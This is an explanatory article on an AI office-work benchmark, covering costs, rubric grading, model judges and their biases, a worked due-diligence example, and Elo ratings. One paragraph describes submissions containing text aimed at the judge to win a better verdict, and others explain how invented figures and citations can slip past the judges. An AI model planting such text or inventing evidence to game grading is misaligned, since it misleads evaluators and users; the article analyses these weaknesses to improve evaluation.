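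A model's list price can thus be a poor guide to a task's cost. Fable 5's prices were twice those of Opus 4.8, but it cost three times as much per task at launch, so it must also have used more tokens or used the cache less. Claude Sonnet 5's standard prices are 40% lower than Opus 4.8's, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that it cost about 15% more per task on the Intelligence Index. On AA-Briefcase, it took about three times as many turns as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

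### What a higher rating costs

GLM-5.2 was the best value near the top of the first ranking. It rated about 90 points below Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much. GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort cost more than GLM-5.2 and rated lower, but it was faster, so someone who needed a draft within 15 minutes might still have preferred it.

The best choice of model also depends on how the work is used and checked afterwards. Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91, so a full run costs roughly $940 for each fully correct submission. That figure understates Fable 5's value, since a financial model that misses one criterion may still save an analyst a day. But the user doesn't know in advance which submissions are correct, and a person's time to check one could easily cost more than the $31 average for running a task. A more expensive model may be cheaper overall if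 it leaves fewer mistakes to find.

Opus 5, which took the lead in July, shows how the last few points become more expensive:

| Opus 5 effort setting | Rating, July 2026 | Minutes per task | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1606 | 25.7 | 76 | $10.41 |
| Xhigh | 1693 | 34.3 | 91 | $14.26 |
| Max | 1720 | 36.2 | 103 | $17.79 |

Moving from high to xhigh adds 87 points for $3.85 per task, while moving from xhigh to max adds only 27 points for another $3.53. For most work, xhigh looks like the more sensible setting, unless small improvements are very valuable.

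The same level of performance quickly became cheaper. Five weeks after the launch of AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 at high effort rated 32 points above Fable 5 and cost less than half as much, even using the lower July estimate of Fable 5's cost.

By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places, all at max effort. Artificial Analysis charts their costs on its live page but doesn't discuss them in the text. You can't tell from the model names which costs more per task. Sonnet has usually been Anthropic's cheaper line per token, but Sonnet 5 cost more per task than Opus 4.8 because it took so many more turns.

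## How the work is graded

Language models give each AA-Briefcase submission three grades, one for meeting the rubric, one for analysis and one for presentation. At launch, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on the rubric and analysis, and joint first with Claude Opus 4.8 on presentation.

### Rubric checks

Each task has a rubric, which is a list of checks written in advance. They cover whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements buried in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. A judge marks each check as a pass or a fail and gives a short explanation.

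Artificial Analysis tells the judge to give no partial credit and to fail a check if any required element is missing, materially wrong or unsupported. Many checks in the public due diligence project have three or four elements, and a submission that gets three of four right still fails the check. Fable 5's 3% is therefore the share of tasks on which it got every element of every check right.

The judge can only use evidence from inside the submission. For example, a workbook called "reconciled_forecast" gets no credit for its name if its figures are not reconciled.

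Rubric checks cover either accuracy or critical insight. Accuracy checks cover facts, calculations and required contents, such as whether a financial model includes the scenarios the client asked for. They can also cover format, including page limits and house style. Critical insight checks cover problems that the task writers left in the files. The agent may have to reconcile two sources that disagree, or avoid a trap. For example, a broker may give a flattering account of a company that an independent expert disputes, and an agent that copies the broker's account will fail the check.

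The two kinds of check overlap. One accuracy check in the public project passes only if the agent uses an expert's revised market share instead of an earlier draft figure, so it also tests how the agent handles conflicting sources. Both kinds count towards the same pass rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a model is bad at arithmetic or at deciding which source to trust.

Critical insight checks are probably harder to write fairly, because two good analysts might resolve the same conflict differently. The public project's checks often allow for this by accepting a range of figures, or several ways of pointing out that a source is outdated.

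### The two comparisons

For the other two grades, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge compares their analysis on how thorough, rigorous and well supported it is, and their presentation on how professional it looks. Each task has its own criteria for both. In the public project, these include details as small as whether any shapes on a page overlap.

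A comparison can capture qualities that are hard to turn into a pass-or-fail criterion, such as whether an argument is easy to follow. But it can't show whether either submission is good, so AA-Briefcase also needs the rubric.

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some good evidence on the strengths of rubric scoring and pairwise comparison. The two methods are hard to test against each other because the tester first has to know which documents are better without relying on either method. The researchers got around this by having Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended quality levels, using prompts designed to make them better or worse. The 30 tasks came from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Practising attorneys then scored the documents with expert-written rubrics and also compared them in pairs, which gave 1,539 rubric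 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The comparisons matched the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, averaging 0.908 against 0.150 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They also took the attorneys less than half as long. The same pattern held when language models did the grading.

The 0.908 result came from combining roughly 50 comparisons per task, and a single comparison was much less reliable. It favoured the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores and about 50% for guessing. The improvement from combining comparisons is encouraging for AA-Briefcase's ratings, which pool verdicts from 91 tasks, but the verdict on any one pair of submissions is weak evidence.

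The experiment may also overstate how well comparisons work. A prompt that asks for a better or worse document probably changes its general thoroughness and style, which an experienced reader notices quickly. A wrong figure in one spreadsheet cell is much easier to miss when comparing two long submissions, but a rubric check that states the right figure should catch it. The result is a good reason to use comparisons alongside a rubric, but gives little support for dropping the rubric.

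### The judges

Artificial Analysis uses one panel of judges for the rubric and another for the comparisons. Both panels have a model from each of three developers. The effort settings are in brackets.

| Developer | Rubric checks | Comparisons, since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | Claude Opus 5 (high) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) |

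Artificial Analysis picks one of the panel's three judges for each verdict instead of having them vote, and it balances the selection so that no judge dominates. The same judge grades a given rubric check for every model, so no model does worse just because it got a harsher judge.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the comparison panel with newer models but kept the same rubric panel. It doesn't explain why, but it likely wanted to keep rubric pass rates from June and December comparable. If it replaced a rubric judge, it would have to regrade every earlier submission on the checks assigned to the new judge. The new comparison judges may also favor different qualities than the old ones did. Artificial Analysis doesn't state in its published method whether it repeated the earlier comparisons with the new judges.

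Who judged the comparisons at launch is unclear. The launch article names no judges, and the version history doesn't name the models removed in September. Kira (2026), in *What is AA-Briefcase?*, an article for the customer-service software company eesel, lists Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These models also make up the rubric panel, and the benchmark plausibly started with one panel for everything. But Kira also describes the three judges as deciding every comparison together. Either the method has changed since, or the article was imprecise, so the list is best treated as unconfirmed.

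### How much depends on which judge is chosen

Using one judge per verdict costs about a third as much as using all three. The loss in reliability depends on how often the three would disagree.

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) measured agreement between judges for three slightly older models from the same developers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models scored records of 92 runs in which agents turned web designs into working code. Their agreement on the kappa scale (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.46 with rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 on the same runs with rubrics written by experienced engineers.

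Gupta and Chandwani credit the improvement to criteria that a judge can observe directly. A judge can tell from the record whether an agent created the file of shared design settings before building the page components, whereas "good planning" is open to interpretation. AA-Briefcase's checks should benefit too, because they also come from people with experience of the work and, at least in the public project, are very specific. Judges may also agree more easily on a pass or fail than on a score from LH-Bench's five-point scale.

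An agreement of 0.60 still leaves plenty of disagreement, so some AA-Briefcase submissions would probably pass a check under one judge and fail it under another. Across hundreds of checks, this has little effect on the average pass rate, but it has more effect on the share of tasks with a perfect score. If a submission meets all 11 checks on a task, and the judges recognize this 95% of the time for each check, it would get a perfect score only 57% of the time. Wrongly passed checks affect the share less, because a submission with several faults would get a perfect score only if the judges missed every fault. Fable 5's true share of fully correct tasks could therefore be somewhat higher than 3%, if the checks themselves are sound.

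### Do the judges favour their own family?

Artificial Analysis says it uses panels to reduce bias towards submissions from the judge's own model or family. This is a risk because the judges also compete. Opus 4.8 came second in June, and Opus 5 took the lead in July. Hiding the model's name may not prevent this bias, since a judge could prefer writing that resembles its own.

Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias. Suppose a Claude judge picks the Claude submission 60% of the time when the two are equally good. If it judged every comparison, Claude models would gain about 70 points on the usual Elo scale. Because it judges only a third of them, the overall win rate is only about 53%, a gain of roughly 23 points.

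When Claude faces a GPT or Gemini model, the opponent's judge might have a similar bias that cancels out even that. But Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have no judge on either panel, so nothing would offset the bias when their models face Claude. The grading is therefore less fair to labs without a judge than to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In early December, Anthropic's models held the first six places in the ranking. The 23-point bias imagined above could not explain this on its own. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811, 82 points above Meta's best model. Google's best model was further back, and no OpenAI model made the top 15, although Google and OpenAI both have judges on the panels. The real bias could be larger or smaller. Artificial Analysis could settle the question by publishing each judge's ratings separately.

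It has looked for this bias in Harvey LAB-AA, its test of legal work, and reports finding very little. That is reassuring, but Harvey LAB-AA uses different judge models from AA-Briefcase, and all three grade every criterion. The published method for AA-Briefcase doesn't include a similar check for this bias.

### Biases that the judges share

Rotating the judges does not correct a bias they all share. In their review of earlier research, Yang and colleagues note that model judges are sensitive to an answer's length and position. RAND, an American research organization, also describes existing methods as biased, fragile and often inconsistent with expert judgement, particularly in specialized fields.

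If a judge tends to prefer the first submission it sees, the tester can put each model first about half the time, so that the bias makes individual verdicts noisier without helping any particular model. Artificial Analysis assigns positions at random and hides the models' names in GDPval-AA, its version of OpenAI's office-work test. It probably does the same for AA-Briefcase, which has the same comparison judges, but the benchmark's description doesn't confirm this.

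Length is a harder problem, because a longer report may be better. The analytical comparison rewards thoroughness, so it will often favor longer reports, and sometimes should. But a model could win by adding pages that a busy manager would not want to read. Under the public project's criteria, judges should not mistake a dense page for a polished one, which partly guards against this. Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but doesn't describe doing so for AA-Briefcase.

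The judges may also share limits in ability. By early December, Opus 5 at max effort ranked 15th, so it was judging between submissions from several models that do this work better than it does. Judging is often easier than doing the work, especially when a rubric check states the right answer. The analytical comparison provides less such guidance, and a judge may well miss a subtle flaw in a forecast if it would have made the same mistake.

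A submission might also contain text aimed at the judge, such as a claim that it meets every requirement. In the prompt for its legal test, Artificial Analysis tells judges to ignore anything in a submission that is addressed to them or requests a different verdict. The published rubric prompt for AA-Briefcase includes an instruction to look for evidence in the submission, but no such warning. Artificial Analysis has not reported any model trying this, but adding the warning would be an easy precaution.

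### No published comparison with human graders

Neither the launch article nor the published method gives a figure for how closely AA-Briefcase's judges agree with human experts. This gap is significant because so much of the benchmark depends on the judges. The most direct way to test them would be to have experts grade a sample of the same submissions.

The company has made this kind of check for Humanity's Last Exam, where it chose the grading model partly by comparing the model's verdicts with human ones. But that result doesn't carry over, because deciding whether a short answer matches the official one is much easier than grading a board presentation. DeliverBench, by contrast, reported its judge's agreement with experts, on a small sample.

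Artificial Analysis could run such a study on the public due diligence project without revealing any private tasks. It would need to report the rubric checks and the two comparisons separately, because judges that are good at confirming a stated fact may be poor at recognizing good analysis. It would also have to show more than agreement among the judges, since graders can agree because they respond to the same superficial features, as Yang and colleagues point out.

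### What the judges do not see

A rubric judge uses only the submission, the task instructions and the check to decide whether the work is right. It does not get the source files, because a task can involve hundreds of them and sending them for every check would be slow and expensive.

This works reasonably well for anything the rubric covers. If the correct customer count is 41,200, the check can include that number, and the judge only needs to see whether the submission uses it, so an invented figure of 45,000 would fail the check.

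The grading can miss invented claims elsewhere in the submission. For example, an agent might add that a competitor's profit margin is 14% and cite an email from the finance director that contains no such figure. If no check concerns the competitor's margin, the invention does not lower the agent's score. Even if a check asks for cited evidence, the judge is told not to fail a submission merely because it cannot open the source. It should assess whether a citation is "present, specific, and well-formed", and an invented one can be all of those.

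A made-up figure might even help in the analytical comparison, because a precise number with a citation can look better supported than an honest statement that the files don't give the figure. Whether it does depends on what the judges receive, and Artificial Analysis has not published their prompt. The same three models get the reference files when they judge GDPval-AA. If they also get the relevant files on AA-Briefcase, they could catch some made-up figures, but they would have to search hundreds of documents to do so.

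Artificial Analysis already identifies the smallest set of files that a model must read to pass each check. It could send those files to the rubric judges at little extra cost. That would help the judges verify the claims that a check covers, but it wouldn't help them catch the invented margin.

### How Harvey LAB-AA deals with invented claims

Artificial Analysis grades its legal test, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, more strictly. The test has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, and each task has between 44 and 90 criteria. A submission gets no credit for a task if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. A material hallucination is an invented or false claim that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

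Artificial Analysis developed this version with Harvey, whose studies had found that hallucinations were a major factor when lawyers chose between two otherwise thorough documents. One judge first compares the submission with the source documents and lists possible false claims, with quotations as evidence. A second, more sceptical judge then goes back to the documents and confirms or dismisses each one. The judges look for claims that contradict the documents, claims attributed to documents that don't contain them, and specific statements about the case with no basis in the file. They don't assess whether the legal reasoning is correct.

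The results show how much a rubric can miss:

| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

The last column averages the three judges' verdicts. Muse Spark 1.3 passed more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 and would rank first on the rubric alone, but it also averaged more than 1.5 material hallucinations per task. Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index, passed slightly fewer criteria but earned full credit more than twice as often.

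The hallucination figures may favour OpenAI's models, because Artificial Analysis uses one of them, GPT-6 Sol, to find hallucinations. Every OpenAI entry in the top 15 averaged 0.09 or fewer per task, while the lowest figure for any other developer was 0.36. GPT-6 Sol might find the inventions of related models more plausible, and Artificial Analysis's test for favouritism appears to have covered the judges that grade the rubric, not the hallucination check. A gap this large is probably mostly real, but a second checker from another developer would make it more convincing.

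It is also hard to tell how much the new penalty for hallucinations changed the ranking, because Artificial Analysis updated the tasks, criteria and judges at the same time. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in the original version, with full credit on 14.2% of tasks. The later Fable 5.2 earned full credit on half that share in version 1.1, but these changes mean the two scores are not comparable.

The legal results make the gap in AA-Briefcase's grading harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which ranked second and third on AA-Briefcase in early December, averaged 0.59 and 0.75 material hallucinations per legal task. The Opus 5.5 figure is from Artificial Analysis, as cited in OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, which promotes a competing product. Both Claude models may invent more or less in a financial model than in a legal memo, but AA-Briefcase's rubric could not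 be used to tell which, because its judges cannot recognize an invention outside the checks.

Adding a similar check to AA-Briefcase would be difficult because its files contradict each other by design. A wrong customer count could still appear in a spreadsheet, so the checker would have to distinguish figures the agent made up from those it took from an outdated source. Both would mislead a client, but only a made-up figure is a hallucination. A simpler start would be to count only the claims that have no basis in any of the files and report that number alongside the rating.

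## A worked example from the public due-diligence project

AA-Briefcase Lite, the project that Artificial Analysis lets anyone download, is about a fictional New Zealand egg producer called Aurora Eggs. Halberd, a fictional private-equity firm, is assessing Aurora as a possible purchase, so it needs to know how large Aurora's market is and how strong the company's position in it is.

Investors call this kind of investigation commercial due diligence. *Commercial Due Diligence* (2025), a guideline from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes it as an objective enquiry that challenges a company's business plan and financial projections. The work typically takes three to six weeks, partly because investigators may have to interview customers, suppliers and industry experts. An agent can't interview anyone, so it relies on the interviews and other records in the files.

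The project has 67 sources in 147 files, four tasks and 63 rubric checks (about 16 per task), which makes it much smaller than the average private project. Artificial Analysis presents the public material as a representative week of a project. The public project is easier than the scored ones, so a model that does well on it could still do badly on the private tasks. It is more useful for seeing what the tasks and checks look like.

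Two of the deliverables show most of the difficulties: a written overview of the market, and a spreadsheet that estimates the market's size.

### The brief and the house rules

For the market overview, the agent gets the usual descriptions of the project, the week and the task. The sample submissions consist of two files, market_overview.pdf and market_overview.tex. The .tex file contains the document's text and layout as code in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The agent writes this code and then runs a program that turns it into a PDF.

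The agent also has to find out how Halberd wants the work done. A standards document in the files requires amounts in US dollars, converted at the firm's own exchange rates, and forbids a recommendation. An agent that goes straight to the information about eggs could miss both rules.

An agent can easily follow only half of the exchange-rate rule, by converting to US dollars at the wrong rate. If Halberd's rate were US$0.60 to the New Zealand dollar and an agent used US$0.57 because it remembered that rate from its training, it would convert a market of NZ$455 million to US$259 million instead of US$273 million. Both amounts look reasonable, but US$259 million would not match Halberd's other documents. Firms often fix a rate to keep their documents consistent, even when it differs from the market rate on the day.

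The ban on recommendations goes against what a well-informed agent might expect. According to ICAEW, people who do commercial due diligence normally recommend ways to reduce the risks they find, and their clients use the findings to decide whether to invest. An agent that knows this might end with a paragraph of advice, which would be good practice in many firms but would break Halberd's rule. To do the task well, the agent has to look for the client's own instructions and put them ahead of its general knowledge of the profession.

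### Two figures for Aurora's market share

The overview has to include Aurora's market share, and the files contain two figures for it. An early chat message gives 15%, but an expert gives 18% in a later interview. A submission passes the check if its figure is between 17% and 19%, so an agent that uses the figure from the chat message fails it.

Averaging the two figures gives 16.5%, which is also wrong. The later figure corrects the earlier one, so the average still includes the mistake. Averaging can make sense when two estimates are equally good, such as two surveys from the same month. An agent might average the figures here because that seems cautious, even though the evidence favours the later one.

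A small weakness of the accepted range is that an agent could land inside it by the wrong method, averaging the figures and rounding 16.5% up to 17%. The judge receives only the submission, so it could detect the mistake only if the agent showed its working. A narrower range would prevent this, but it might also fail an agent that had good reason to report a slightly different figure.

To get the share right, the agent has to find the interview and then prefer it to the chat message. In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how hard these two steps are. They simulated 30 workplace projects in which people share results, notice errors and issue corrections, while the old versions stay in the files. They asked ten models 1,613 questions about the records. A search system gave each model the 10 or 50 records that seemed most relevant to the question.

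With 10 records, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 67.5% of the questions that only required extracting a stated fact, but 36.3% of those where sources conflicted. With 50 records, it answered 77.6% and 55.2%. The extra records helped almost twice as much on the questions with conflicts, probably because the correction was often missing from the first 10. But a gap of 22 points remained even with 50 records.

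These percentages don't transfer directly to AA-Briefcase, where an agent can decide when to stop searching. An agent that finds the 15% figure could search again for anything that confirms or contradicts it, but it has no obvious reason to, because nothing about the chat message shows that a correction exists.

The market-share trap is also fairly easy. The later source is better informed, so an agent that always uses the newest figure would reach the same answer as one that always uses the expert's. It would be harder if the expert had given 18% first and somebody had then mentioned 15% in a chat. The agent would have to work out whether the chat message contained new information or repeated an old estimate.

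*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on the records of a simulated company, has questions that are harder in another way because no record states the answer. In one example, a customer's contract shows a service credit of 0%, meaning no discount for poor service, but a salesperson had promised the customer on a recorded call five percentage points for every month with an urgent support request, up to a limit of 15. The agent has to find the call, count the months in the support records, and apply the limit. There were four such months, which would make 20%, so the limit applies and the correct credit is 15%.

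The best agent in that test answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models never got more than 6 right. By comparison, Aurora's market share is stated as a number in the files, and the agent only has to recognize which number is right.

### The outdated split and the broker

The files also contain two versions of the split between production systems, which are ways of keeping hens, such as barn and free-range. The outdated version is 33%, 33% and 34%, and the current one is about 40%, 40% and 20%.

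The old figures add up to 100%, so an agent could check its arithmetic and still get the split wrong. The old split would make the third system look about 70% larger than it is, and an investor might then give that system too much weight when estimating future demand or the cost of new buildings. An even split should perhaps make a careful analyst suspicious, since people often use equal thirds as a placeholder, but the agent would need the newer source to confirm the error.

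A third trap involves judgement more than numbers. A broker gives a flattering account of the family's governance (how the family makes decisions about the business and who has control), but an independent expert disputes it.

Neither account can be checked with a calculation, but what each person stands to gain is a better clue to reliability than which account is more recent. Brokers commonly earn a fee when a sale goes through, so they have a reason to make a family-owned company sound well run. ICAEW expects investigators to show "professional scepticism" by keeping a questioning mind and critically assessing the information they receive. It considers protection against bias especially important when the seller commissions the report.

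The broker could still be right, since a broker may know the family well and an expert can be mistaken. A good overview could attribute the view to the broker and explain why the expert disagrees. Leaving out the broker's view would be weaker, because Halberd may hear the same flattering account directly and would benefit from knowing that somebody has challenged it.

Gruenbaum and colleagues use a similar conflict. In their simulated company, a salesperson records in the official sales system that a customer dropped a purchase because of timing, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage of the company's service. An agent would naturally look in the sales system first. As with Aurora's broker, the most convenient source comes from someone with an interest in how the events are presented.

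### A spreadsheet that should keep two answers

The spreadsheet task is to estimate the market's size by two methods. A top-down estimate starts with a broad total and narrows it to the relevant part, while a bottom-up estimate builds a total from smaller figures, such as the number of eggs sold and their price. Analysts often use both because each can reveal mistakes in the other.

The top-down estimate comes to about NZ$455 million. The bottom-up estimate must fall between NZ$513 million and NZ$567 million. That range is exactly 5% either side of NZ$540 million, which is presumably the task writers' own answer. That answer is about 19% higher than the top-down estimate.

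The agent has to keep both estimates and explain the gap. Adjusting the assumptions until the two figures match, or reporting only the average (about NZ$498 million), would make the spreadsheet look tidier but hide from Halberd how uncertain the market's size is.

Such a gap can have ordinary causes. One method might use the prices that shops pay and the other the prices that shoppers pay. One might include eggs that restaurants and food manufacturers buy, while the other leaves them out. The estimates might also cover different years. The agent would have to use the files to find out which of these general possibilities applies to Aurora's market, because Halberd would learn very little from a remark that "the methods differ".

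The accepted range leaves limited room for error. If people bought 90 million dozen eggs a year at an average of NZ$6 a dozen, sales would total NZ$540 million. An agent that used a price of NZ$6.50, an error of about 8%, would estimate NZ$585 million and fail, even if the rest of its spreadsheet were right. But an agent that overestimated the price and underestimated the number of eggs could pass because the two mistakes offset each other.

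In this task, the agent has to keep both market sizes because they come from different methods. In the market-share conflict, it has to choose one figure and drop the other, since 15% and 18% are an earlier and a later version of the same estimate. An agent therefore can't apply a single rule, such as "use the latest number" or "always show the full range", throughout the project.

An analyst would have to settle Aurora's market share before using the company's accounts to judge which market size fits better. If the share is measured by sales value, the correct 18% share implies annual sales of about NZ$82 million in a NZ$455 million market and about NZ$97 million in a NZ$540 million market. But the outdated 15% share of the larger market gives NZ$81 million, so accounts showing sales of about NZ$82 million would seem to support either combination.

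### Checks that contain several requirements

Reconciling the market estimates means producing a reasonable top-down figure, producing a bottom-up figure inside the range, keeping both, and explaining the gap. A single check in AA-Briefcase Lite can have four requirements like these, with no partial credit for meeting only some of them.

This can make a pass rate much lower than the share of requirements the agent meets. The table shows how often a submission would pass a check if it met each requirement independently and with the same probability.

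| Chance of meeting each requirement | One requirement | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

In practice, the requirements are often related. An agent that never finds the expert interview will probably miss every requirement that depends on it, and one that reads the interview carefully may meet them all. The drop is therefore smaller than in the table, but a rubric pass rate of 40% still doesn't mean that 60% of the work is wrong.

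Guides to writing rubrics usually advise against such bundling. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms, and recommends splitting it in two. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists bundling among nine ways a rubric can fail.

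In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) tested how much combining several requirements in one criterion affects scores. They used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. They split each criterion that required "all of the following" into its parts, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model grade the same answers again. Scores rose by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained such a criterion, but by only 2.7 points across the whole benchmark, because most conversations had none.

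The effect could be larger in AA-Briefcase if the private rubrics bundle requirements as often as the public one does. However, some public checks accept any of several ways of showing that a source is outdated, and Dixit and Hosseini found that such "at least one of" criteria raised scores compared with separate criteria. Splitting these checks would make little sense in Aurora's case, because a reader needs only one clear warning that the production figures are old.

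Their results are more reassuring about rankings, because the order of the six models they compared did not change after they split both types of criteria. AA-Briefcase is a very different test, so this isn't strong evidence about its ranking, but there is no obvious reason why bundling would favour one developer. It might favour models that do a few things completely over models that do many things nearly right, though whether that is a fault depends on what the user needs.

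It can be reasonable to keep some requirements together. Two market estimates without an explanation could confuse Halberd more than they help, and an explanation is of little use if one of the estimates is badly wrong. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that whoever wrote a criterion may have intended "all of". There is less reason to combine requirements that are independent. For instance, if a check required both the right market share and the right production split, a failure would hide that the agent had resolved one conflict correctly.

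Bundling also affects how much each requirement counts. If every check has the same weight, a simple formatting rule with its own check can count as much as the whole reconciliation. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more of the score to less essential requirements. But they used a language model to simulate the experts who judged the rubrics, so the result may partly reflect that model's biases.

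Artificial Analysis could split the checks and still keep strict pass-or-fail grading, which is worth keeping. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research reports, found that agreement between human and model graders was about 20 points higher with two possible grades than with three. Some of that increase is expected, since it is easier to agree when there are fewer options. Still, a judge can decide more consistently whether a bottom-up estimate is in the range than whether a reconciliation deserves half credit. Four separate verdicts on the reconciliation would give the agent credit for the parts it got right without asking a judge to award half credit.

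Splitting the checks would not change the share of tasks with a perfect score, such as Claude Fable 5's 3%, unless it changed the judges' mistakes, because a perfect submission has to meet every requirement however they are grouped. Splitting them could change the finding that no model at launch met more than half of the criteria on 31 tasks. On some of those tasks, a model may have met well over half of the individual requirements and still failed most of the checks.

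### Comparing two market overviews

The rubric can confirm that two overviews both give the right market share, but deciding which is the better document requires the comparisons on analysis and presentation.

Two hypothetical overviews pass the same rubric checks. The first attributes the 18% share to the expert interview and explains that it replaces an earlier estimate. It also describes the disagreement over the family's governance and points out that the broker has an interest in the sale. The second gives the same share and mentions the disagreement in one sentence, without explaining why it matters. The first should win on analytical quality because it is more thorough and better supported, and Halberd could trace its conclusions to the evidence.

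The presentation comparison could have the opposite result. Suppose the first overview squeezes its explanation into small type, and a text box covers part of the chart of production systems. The second has readable text, clear headings and enough space around the chart. Under the public criteria, the second should win. The overlap in the first overview may not be obvious in the LaTeX code, but the agent could have found it by looking at the finished PDF and then moved the text box.

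A third overview might look better than both but use the outdated 15% share. It could deservedly win on presentation, and perhaps even win on analysis if the judge doesn't know the correct share, but the rubric check would still catch the error.

Artificial Analysis also displays market overviews from a representative set of models on its website, along with each overview's grades.

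## How grades become a single rating

Artificial Analysis ranks models by one number, the AA-Briefcase Elo. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1587 and Claude Opus 4.8 had about 1356. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 to every rating would leave the comparison between models unchanged. The 231-point gap means that Fable 5 should beat Opus 4.8 in about 79% of their matches, where a match compares two models' work on the same task.

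### From wins to ratings

Elo ratings take their name from Arpad Elo, a physicist who devised them for chess. The formula for the stronger player's expected win rate is:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 231 points, so its odds of beating Opus 4.8 are about 3.8 to 1. That is a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−231/400)), or about 0.79.

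| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 231 | 79% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 720 | 98% |

The last row roughly matches the gap between Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at launch. Win rates commonly count a tie as half a win for each side, but Artificial Analysis doesn't explain how it counts ties.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published an equivalent formula in 1952. In their model, each competitor has a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If Opus 4.8 has a strength of 1 and Fable 5 has a strength of 3.78, Fable 5's chance of winning is 3.78 divided by 4.78, which is again 79%. An Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale.

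The two systems estimate ratings differently. In chess, a player's rating changes after every game, and the size of the change depends on how surprising the result was and on a setting the organizers choose. Updating after each game suits people, whose skill changes over time, but a model's submissions are fixed, so the order of the matches should not affect its rating. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on such settings. The Bradley-Terry method has no such settings, and the researchers thought it could be the best option for large datasets in which every AI has the same number of comparisons.

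A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once to find the ratings that make those results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With only two models, if A wins 79 of 100 matches, the fit sets the rating gap that gives A a 79% chance of winning.

With three models, the ratings usually have to be a compromise between the results. For example, if each pair plays 100 matches, A might beat B in 79, B beat C in 63, and A beat C in 80. Taken separately, these results suggest that A is 230 points above B, B is 92 above C, and A is 241 above C. The first two gaps add up to 322, not 241, so no set of ratings can match all three results. The best fit puts A about 202 points above B and B about 72 above C. The expected win rates are then 76%, 60% and 83%, all within about three points of the real results.

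Artificial Analysis describes its method as "a maximum-likelihood Elo aggregation", which is in effect a Bradley-Terry fit reported on the Elo scale. The chatbot ranking LMArena works similarly, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides public code for fitting the model.

The fit determines only the differences between ratings, so the scale needs a fixed point. GPT-5.5 at medium effort is set at 1000, so a rating of 1000 means "as good as that model" and is not tied to a professional standard.

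### Combining the three grades

The comparisons on analysis and presentation are already matches with a winner or a tie, so their results can be used directly to fit one rating for analysis and another for presentation.

Rubric grades need an extra step because a judge checks each submission separately, so Artificial Analysis turns the results into synthetic matches. If Fable 5 passes ten checks on a task and Opus 4.8 passes nine, Fable 5 can win a match on that task even though no judge has compared the two submissions. Once the grades exist, creating these matches requires no further judging. With 30 models and 91 tasks, there would be 39,585 possible pairings.

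The published method doesn't specify whether a synthetic match covers a whole task or a single check, and the choice could make a large difference to the ratings. Suppose two models both pass the same nine of a task's 16 checks, and the first model also passes a tenth. If the match covers the whole task, the first model wins. If each check is a match, it wins one and ties 15, which gives it 8.5 out of 16, or 53%. If the same pattern held on every task, matching by check would put the models about 22 points apart, while matching by task would give the first model a perfect record, which suggests an enormous gap.

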